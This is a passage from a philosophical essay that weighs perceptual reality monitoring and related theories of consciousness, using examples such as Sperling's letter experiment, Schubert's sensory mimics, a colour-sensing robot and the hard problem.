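Michel and Lau also ask why the argument should count especially against their theory. Attention schema theory, for example, holds that consciousness depends on the brain's simplified model of its own attention, and engineers could presumably build a small network with such a model. This shows that the problem is common, which matters when choosing among theories but doesn't make the result any easier to accept.

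### Whether the hardware matters

Michel and Lau respond to the other half of the dilemma by saying that PRM does apply to other systems, so a machine with the right kind of monitoring, connected to beliefs and rational decisions, would in principle be conscious. They add that building one may be much harder than it sounds, though they do not insist on the point.

They caution that a function can often run on different materials, but not on just any material. No one could build a reality monitor out of Swiss cheese, for example. The machine would also have to work as fast as a brain. They suggest that an efficient version, with sensory systems that predict their own input and a general reasoner that receives the results, might have to resemble a nervous system so closely that it would be practically biological.

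If so, Hyper with its attachments would not be conscious, but this is a weak reason to dismiss it. Ordinary computers perform logical operations much faster than brains do, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for the reasoning stage. It could be a problem for the sensory stage, where a computer has to imitate graded, parallel processing with logical operations. But a slow imitation would still run the same algorithm. If Michel and Lau think a slow version would lack experience, they need to explain what speed contributes beyond keeping up with events. If they think it would have experience, the hardware only makes conscious machines difficult to build.

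### How general and how rational

The replies to the complaints about rules and about simple devices conflict. A defender of PRM avoids Dreyfus's critique by saying that the theory requires very little of the reasoner, perhaps only that it form beliefs from what it receives. But the defender also says that the reasoner must be general and rational, so that simple devices don't count as conscious. Adding requirements makes the theory more like the picture Dreyfus attacked, while removing them makes it easier to satisfy with a camera and a few programs.

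The two replies are compatible if "general" describes what beliefs can be about and what they can do, rather than how the system processes them. The woman's belief that a dog is beside the path can change where she walks, what she tells the neighbour and whether she brings a torch tomorrow. A network that learned from examples could use a belief in all these ways without explicit rules. The two-unit device isn't general in this sense because its second unit does only one thing.

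"Rational" is harder to interpret in a way that suits both replies. If it required valid logical inference, young infants and most animals might fail, and PRM would face the same difficulty as Rolls's theory does with the yelping dog. If it required only that beliefs respond sensibly to evidence, a simple program that updates probabilities might pass. Lau wants to include monkeys and very young children, so he needs the weaker reading and must then rely on generality to exclude the program. Generality easily excludes a program that tracks the probability of a single event, but a program that does this for everything a house robot might encounter is harder to exclude.

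## Whether symbolic processing bears on how experience feels

Michel distinguishes the "consciousness question" of why some states are conscious and others are not from the "quality question" of why conscious states feel the way they do. PRM answers only the first. If a house robot met all of PRM's conditions, the theory would imply that some of its perceptual states were conscious, but not what it was like for the robot to see red, or why seeing green was any different.

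Symbols might affect whether a percept is conscious without affecting how it feels. In PRM, a percept becomes conscious when the discriminator sends the belief system a pointer to it, so a symbol helps determine whether the woman sees the shape by the path. It doesn't follow that the pointer affects how the shape looks to her.

### Quality space theory

Michel answers the quality question by combining PRM with the philosopher David Rosenthal's quality space theory. PRM would also fit other answers, such as the view that how an experience feels depends on what it represents.

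According to quality space theory, a red surface and a green one look different because people can tell them apart, although most people would reverse that explanation. A surface looks red to someone who can easily tell it from green, can tell it from yellow to some extent, and finds it about equally hard to tell from orange and from pink. Every colour has its own profile of such abilities. Red and pink have similar profiles, which is why seeing red feels more like seeing pink than like seeing green.

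Signal detection theory offers a way to draw such a space. Suppose the woman's visual system registers how red or green a surface is and how light it is, with independent noise of standard deviation σ = 1 in each. A neutral grey produces an average response of (0, 0), red produces (3, 0), pink (2.4, 1.8) and green (−3, 0). Her sensitivity to the difference between two colours *i* and *j* is the distance between their average responses, measured in standard deviations:

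$$d'_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert}{\sigma}.$$

Red and pink are 1.9 apart, so if she sees one of the two, she can say which it is 83% of the time. Red and green are 6 apart, so she is right 99.9% of the time.

Michel argues that the discriminator already tracks what quality space theory requires. He quotes the psychologist Roger Shepard, who observed that neurons' absolute firing rate depends on the state of the sense organ as well as on the stimulus, so an organism does better to rely on relative rates. A discriminator that tracks how far a signal rises above the noise also tracks how discriminable the signal is. If discriminability determines how things look, the discriminator tracks that too.

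The example shows a gap in this argument. Red, pink and green are all 3 from neutral grey. A discriminator that compared each only with the baseline would give them the same score, so its output would not indicate that pink is closer to red than to green. Michel allows that the discriminator may also track differences between features, but it would not need to do so just to separate signals from noise.

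Lau's explanation relies on the addresses that pointers contain. Phillips and Brown explain that similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons in the sensory cortex. If a pointer refers to activity by its place among all possible sensory activity, similar percepts will have similar addresses, and the discriminator will register their similarity without extra processing. Lau thinks this also helps explain why experiences are hard to describe. The discriminator has only an address, and the activity at that address is in an analog format that does not translate easily into words.

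In a computer, neighbouring addresses can hold unrelated things, such as a date and a surname. Lau's addresses are informative only because they follow the layout of the sensory cortex. The similarity between red and pink therefore comes from the graded signals, and the pointer preserves it by being less arbitrary than an ordinary symbol. Smell is a problem for this account because the olfactory areas have no such orderly layout. Lau replies that physical positions don't matter, because an animal's visual system would perform the same computations if its neurons were scrambled but kept their connections. Phillips and Brown doubt that this reply is enough.

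Experiments on taste give some support to the idea that experiences feel similar when they involve similar sensory activity. Rolls reports that researchers calculated the distances between tastes from the firing of neurons in the taste cortex of macaques, and that these closely matched the distances calculated from people's ratings of how the tastes differed.

Similarities might still not fully determine how an experience feels. In the colour example, swapping red and green and moving pink to its mirror-image position would leave every distance unchanged. Someone whose experiences of red and green were the reverse of the woman's would then pass the same tests. Defenders can reply that the full range of human colours is too asymmetrical for such a swap to go unnoticed. They can also say that no difference in feeling remains once all the similarities are the same, but this assumes that quality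 space theory is true.

### A robot with colour sensors

Michel borrows from Lau's book a robot with noisy colour sensors, a discriminator and a general, rational belief system. If noise activates the red sensor and the discriminator marks the activity as reflecting the world, the robot becomes strongly disposed to believe that something red is there. If people tell it that nothing red is there, it could report that it knows this but still feels the urge to believe otherwise. If engineers made the discriminator blind to the red signals, the robot would form no perceptual beliefs about red, even though its sensors still responded.

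Suppose the red and blue sensors lie side by side and produce almost the same signal. The discriminator may output a pointer to the same address whichever colour is present, and the belief system will then form the same belief each time. The robot can learn from people that the surfaces differ, but it might report that they are "just the same to me". If someone asks whether yellow is more like pink or blue, the robot will answer based on how its own sensors respond, regardless of how physically similar the surfaces are.

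Michel thinks this goes some way towards giving the robot a subjective perspective, and that the robot is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would be like. Lau concedes that some people will still find it hard to believe that the robot has experiences. He asks whether they have a more plausible candidate, such as an inactive set of logic gates or a piece of brain tissue in a dish. But the robot could be the most plausible candidate and still have no experiences.

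The robot's reports are more impressive than those of a program that recites what people say about colours, because they follow from how its own sensors and pointers work. But they would follow whether or not red looked like anything to the robot. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raises this worry about a simpler machine. He might be able to build a computer that distinguishes red things from green ones, but at first glance it does not seem that either colour would look any particular way to the computer.

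Symbols contribute little to the robot's judgments of similarity. If engineers replaced every address with a random code that still led to the right place, the belief system could still follow the codes, compare the sensor activity directly, and judge pink to be closer to red than to green. But if they changed how the sensors responded, its judgments would change. So if quality space theory is right, the graded signals determine how red looks, and the pointer at most determines whether red looks like anything at all.

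### Intermediate-level theories

The linguist Ray Jackendoff reached a similar division in the 1980s by asking which stage of perception best matches experience. Early visual processing picks out edges and patches of light. An intermediate stage represents the shapes, colours and distances of surfaces from the viewer's position. A late stage identifies objects regardless of viewpoint. When the woman sees a dog from the side, she experiences one flank and not the other. She doesn't experience separate edges, or a dog with no particular viewpoint. Jackendoff concluded that experience has the content of the intermediate stage. On his view, a symbol such as Yang's DOG, which is the same from every angle, would come too late in the process to be part of how the dog looks.

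The philosopher Jesse Prinz added the proposal that these intermediate contents become conscious when attention makes them available to working memory. His theory is therefore an interface view too, since consciousness depends on contents passing from perception towards thought. But in his theory, everything a person experiences comes from the perceptual side.

Cases in which a concept seems to change an experience challenge this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. Someone who sees only curved lines may suddenly see a rabbit, and the figure then seems to have a front and a back, although the lines and the viewpoint haven't changed. Prinz could reply that recognition sends signals back to the intermediate stage and reorganises it. The concept would then be a cause of the new experience but not part of it.

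Rosenthal uses a similar case to defend higher-order theories. A wine-tasting course can change how wine tastes, and a music course can let someone hear oboes as distinct from clarinets for the first time. He thinks the students have acquired new concepts for their experiences, and that this makes it plausible that higher-order thoughts are responsible for how experiences feel. But as the encyclopedia points out, "oaky" describes the wine and "oboe" describes a sound, so these are first-order concepts. It is also possible that practice sharpened the students' perception without any help from the concepts. One could test this by training people to tell the wines apart without giving them words or categories. If their experience changed in the same way, it would be hard to attribute the change to symbols.

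### Whether experience outruns access

Block argues that people experience more than they access. If so, no theory of access could be a complete theory of experience. His best-known evidence comes from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling, who flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters, but they could name only about four. In other trials, a tone just after the letters disappeared indicated which row to report, and people could name about three of the four letters in that row. They didn't know beforehand which row it would be, so they must have retained about three letters from every row, or about nine in total.

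Block argues that people experienced nearly all of the letters in detail but could hold only about four in working memory. Local theorists can explain this easily, since they think activity in sensory areas is enough for experience. If they are right, an interface view describes only which experiences people can report and reason about.

Block's own definition of access allows another reading. Each row of letters was poised for use, because a tone could prompt a person to report it, but people could not use all the rows at once. Similarly, someone with enough money for one coat can afford any one of three coats, but not all three. On this reading, people experienced more than they used, but not more than was available to them.

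Other critics doubt that people experienced the letters in detail. A person might have been conscious that there were letters in every row, but not of which letters they were, until the tone directed attention to one row. Phillips and Brown cite Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher as theorists who deny that experience is as rich as it seems. These theorists appeal to experiments in which people miss large changes to a scene, or fail to see an unexpected object because they are attending to something else. In the most famous one, people watching a ball game closely don't notice a gorilla walking across it. Dennett also suggested that perceptual contents become conscious piecemeal, as people probe them. On this view, a scene seems rich because people find detail wherever they direct their attention.

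These replies have limits. Someone can fully experience two views and still miss the change between them because they fail to compare them. And as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, even what a person attends to at one moment can be very rich, as with the colours and textures of a Van Gogh painting.

Lau wants to respect people's reports that their experience is rich, but he points out that they also report it to be stable. Activity in the sensory areas changes constantly as attention moves, while the scene seems to stay the same. He also cites binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture and the person's experience alternates between the two. Lau claims that early sensory activity remains equally strong for both pictures. If so, that activity cannot determine which picture the person sees. Local theorists can reply that experience depends on later visual areas, or on feedback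 between areas.

PRM could accommodate Sperling's result. The discriminator might send pointers to all twelve letters, while the belief system has time to follow only about four before the activity fades. All twelve letters would then be conscious by Michel's definition. Yang would have more difficulty including them all in conscious access, because his System D mostly handles one thing at a time.

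Brain recordings may not reveal what people experience apart from what they think. In an article on prefrontal decoding, Block accepts that higher-order theories don't require the prefrontal cortex to copy perceptual contents, since pointers to them would be enough. But he argues that when researchers find such contents there, they may have detected a thought that followed the percept. A person who sees a red letter and then thinks about it would produce a signal in the prefrontal cortex even if the experience occurred entirely in the visual areas.

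### Schubert's sensory mimics

The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, in *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, argues that symbols are necessary but not sufficient for experience. He imagines three "sensory mimics", people who rely entirely on descriptions in place of one sense. Bob is deaf and wears glasses that caption speech and other sounds. He can hold a conversation, complain about a noisy motorbike and point out that the radio is playing a favourite song. Alice is blind and wears glasses that murmur descriptions of the scene to her. Charlene has a rare condition that prevents her from feeling pain, and she wears a suit that describes, perhaps through earbuds, where and how badly she is being injured. She says "Ow, my leg!" because this is an efficient way to let others know.

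Alice is close to a buildable version of Block's superblindsight patient. She knows what is in front of her and can act on that knowledge, but has no visual experience. Schubert notes that glasses that caption speech and alarms are already on sale.

Schubert then asks what Bob is missing. Bob and his glasses together receive the same sounds as a hearing person, and the information reaches his conscious mind. It would make no difference if surgeons moved the sound processor into his skull and had it display the same words to his retinas. Schubert concludes that, to produce experience, a brain must combine its descriptions in working memory, from moment to moment, with the stream of signals it derived them from.

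He proposes that in vision, the brain builds a three-dimensional model of visible surfaces, with a colour and brightness at every point. Labels apply directly to these points. Each point on a mug has the equivalent of a label marking it as part of that mug, so a person can move from the whole object to its smallest details. He gives a partial example in machines, a vision system that tagged about 200 points as belonging to a chair and about 100 as belonging to the cushion on it. Other senses have simpler structures. Taste may need five dimensions, and a headache perhaps only six locations with an intensity at each.

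Bob's case supports only half of Schubert's conclusion. Descriptions of sounds evidently don't produce the experience of hearing. But the case doesn't show that a brain with auditory patterns would also need to label them in order to hear, because Bob's brain has no such patterns, and their absence is enough to explain why he hears nothing.

Testing that claim would require someone who has the patterns but lacks the labels. The patient D.F. comes fairly close. After damage to both temporal lobes, she could not recognise objects by their shape or say whether a banana was straight or curved, but she could still see colours and textures. So a person can experience colour without recognising the object that has it. But D.F. still had some labels, since she could recognise colours and sometimes used them to guess what an object was.

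A device for blind people supports the other half of Schubert's claim. It converts camera images into patterns of touch on the back or tongue. At first, wearers feel only a tickling. After controlling the camera for a while, they say that objects seem to be moving towards them. Alice has nothing comparable to learn from, because she hears only words, which do not vary smoothly as she moves her head.

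Quality space theory suggests why captions could not give Bob the experience of sound. How similar two captions look depends on their spelling, so "yell" looks more like "bell" than like "scream", even though a yell sounds more like a scream. A symbol's form need not resemble what it stands for. This lets symbols stand for anything, but it also means that a set of symbols does not automatically preserve the similarities that, according to the theory, determine how experiences feel.

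Schubert also uses the mimics to argue that skilled behaviour doesn't require sensory experience, but this is less certain. He concedes that Alice would rely on touch when walking and might need something like beeps to guide her hand when grasping an object. A beep that varied with distance would be a graded signal, so descriptions alone might not let her behave as a sighted person does.

PRM leads to the same conclusion about Bob, because his discriminator has no activity in his auditory areas to monitor and so sends no pointers to any. A pointer also does part of what Schubert wants, because it connects a symbol to a sensory pattern. But the judgment attached to the pointer concerns only where the signal came from, whereas Schubert's labels describe what the signal represents.

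Charlene's case raises the question of whether a thought could produce a feeling by itself. Rosenthal describes dental patients who seem to feel pain during drilling even though the relevant nerves are dead. Once the dentist explains this, they notice only the sound and vibration. He concludes that the thought that one is in pain can be enough for pain. If this were generally true, Charlene should feel pain whenever a message from her suit made her think she was hurt. Critics suggest instead that the patients' fear produced a first-order state of pain, or a vivid image of one. Block adds that a mere thought about pain should not be awful in the way pain is.

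### Whether thought has a feel of its own

If thoughts have a distinctive feel, symbols might contribute to experience directly, without any percept. Phillips and Brown give the example of thinking about calculus and thinking about cricket. The two surely feel different, but the difference could come from the images, words and emotions that accompany the thoughts.

Suppose two people hear the same radio announcement, but only one knows the language. The announcement seems different to the one who understands it, and some philosophers take the difference to be the feel of understanding. Others reply that someone who knows the language also hears where the words begin and end, pictures what they describe, and perhaps becomes alarmed, which could explain the difference. Prinz, who argues that all consciousness is perceptual, needs a reply of this kind.

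Rolls disagrees with the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who limits phenomenal consciousness to fine-grained content such as an exact shade of red. Rolls replies that when he does mental arithmetic, he is conscious of numbers, which are discrete. But he may be conscious of them by hearing their names in his head or picturing the digits. A harder test would be whether thinking that 17 is odd feels different from thinking that 17 is prime, apart from the words. People who try this disagree, and there is no agreed way to find out who is right.

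PRM does little to explain how thoughts feel, because a thought about calculus isn't meant to reflect the world at present. Rosenthal's quality space theory doesn't explain it either, because it covers only perceptual discriminations. If it covered every discrimination, the thought that 17 is odd and the thought that 17 is prime should feel as different as red and green, since people can tell them apart without error. Phillips and Brown would regard it as a major advance if Lau could extend his framework to thoughts.

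### Animals and infants

If experience required sentence-like reasoning, many creatures would have no experiences. In the test with four cups, children of two and a half did not make the inference that three-year-olds made. This doesn't show that the younger children lack symbols, but if feeling depended on such inferences, a two-year-old who fell over would feel no pain, which few people would accept.

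If consciousness required only a simpler belief system, more creatures would qualify. A dog that expects food when its owner picks up the bowl has something like a belief, which could take the form of a graded expectation. But weakening the requirement also gives symbolic reasoning a smaller role in consciousness, and on PRM the only symbol left might be the pointer.

Higher-order theorists face a further difficulty, because a dog may not be able to represent its own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia reviews several attempts to show that a simple representation would be enough. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro suggested that an animal could think "this is different from that" about its experiences of red and green. But something would have to make the thought about the experiences and not just the colours. He also suggested that animals have a simple concept of seeing, but a dog can follow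 a person's gaze without having any idea that the person is in a mental state. Robert Van Gulick proposed that the higher-order representation could be implicit in how an animal's states affect one another. Almost any animal might then qualify, since any animal that drinks implicitly represents that it is thirsty.

PRM requires less of the animal than most of these proposals, because the discriminator does not need the concept of seeing. Its output only has to mean that a signal reflects the world. Lau still has to explain why the output means this rather than just switching the signal's effects on and off. Studies of animal behaviour have not yet settled whether other species have such a mechanism. Scrub jays, for example, return alone and move food that another bird saw them hide. This suggests that they keep track of what other birds have seen, which is different from checking their own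 sensory signals.

According to Phillips and Brown, Lau expresses some scepticism in his book that many species are conscious, although he thinks that engineers could build relatively simple robots that are. The Transmitter's contributor page for Lau lists an article titled "Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress". This combination of views follows from his theory. A robot with a reality monitor would meet a condition for consciousness that an animal without one would not, even if the animal's brain were much more like a human brain.

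In *Excerpt from BS 196 with Hakwan Lau*, the podcast host Ginger Campbell says she did not find Lau's theory persuasive. She mainly objects that it fails to explain the qualitative side of experience and that it restricts consciousness to a few mammals with the right circuits in the cortex. She cites researchers who think that emotion and consciousness begin below the cortex, and a book arguing that all vertebrates, and maybe even insects, have a basic form of consciousness.

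Some of this restriction comes from anatomy rather than from PRM itself. If a fish or a crow ran the same algorithm in a different part of its brain, it would be conscious according to PRM. Lau could therefore accept that many more kinds of animals are conscious if researchers found the mechanism in them.

Many people are more confident that animals feel things than they are in any theory of consciousness, and would reject a theory that denied it. Carruthers has argued that this confidence may be misleading, because people imagine what it is like to be the animal and, since what they imagine is conscious, assume that the animal's states are too. He could be right about where the intuition comes from. That would weaken one reason for attributing experience to animals, but similarities between human and animal brains would still be another.

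### The hard problem

The "hard problem", a term from the philosopher David Chalmers, is the question of why any processing in the brain comes with experience. He contrasted it with "easy" problems, such as how the brain controls behaviour, which researchers can solve by describing a mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with pain. Nothing about the firing of the nerve fibres involved in pain seems to explain why pain feels the way it does.

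Yang and Bengio set aside the hard problem of subjective experience, and Sritriratanarak and Garcia take no position on it. Schubert instead addresses what he calls the "Pretty Hard Problem", which is how to predict which things have experiences. He thinks the geometry of a sense limits how it can feel, but he doesn't claim that geometry explains the feeling. Anxiety and depression are both unpleasant to varying degrees, yet they feel very different, and he is unsure how much of the difference geometry could explain. He also says that engineers who built a robot to his specification could not be confident that it felt pain.

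Michel and Lau claim more, since PRM is supposed to identify which states people experience. But as Phillips and Brown note, Lau hesitates to say that he has solved the hard problem, and it seems easy to conceive of a "zombie" that has the whole mechanism and experiences nothing. A zombie version of the woman would have the same discriminator, pointers and beliefs. She would cross the road and tell her neighbour about the dog, but she would experience nothing when she saw it.

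Defenders of higher-order theories reply that this objection sets the standard too high. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they say a good explanation only has to give good reason to think that the mechanism is enough for the experience, even if we can still conceive of the mechanism without it. They add that zombies remain conceivable because people can recognise their own experiences directly, using concepts that have no built-in connection with any mechanism, and so can always imagine the experience and the mechanism separately.

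This reply shows that PRM could be true even though zombies are conceivable. It does not establish PRM, because it would equally defend a theory on which the filter controls only belief and report. Choosing between the two theories would require evidence that experience itself changes with the filter's output, and Block and the local theorists deny that existing experiments provide it.

How much we can learn about experience from an account of access therefore depends on whether either can occur without the other. If neither can, the account is at least part of an account of experience, and quality space theory might add which experiences resemble each other. If experience can occur without access, the account may be wrong even about when experience is present. Either way, it does not explain why a signal that reaches the belief system should feel like anything.

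An account of access can still explain some of what people say about experience. The woman can distinguish many more shades of grey than she has words for, and a pointer gives her belief system the location of a shade without a description of it. She would therefore say that the dusk looked a certain way but that she could not put it into words. Lau's robot could say the same about red for the same reasons, and this explanation would work just as well if red did not look like anything to the robot.
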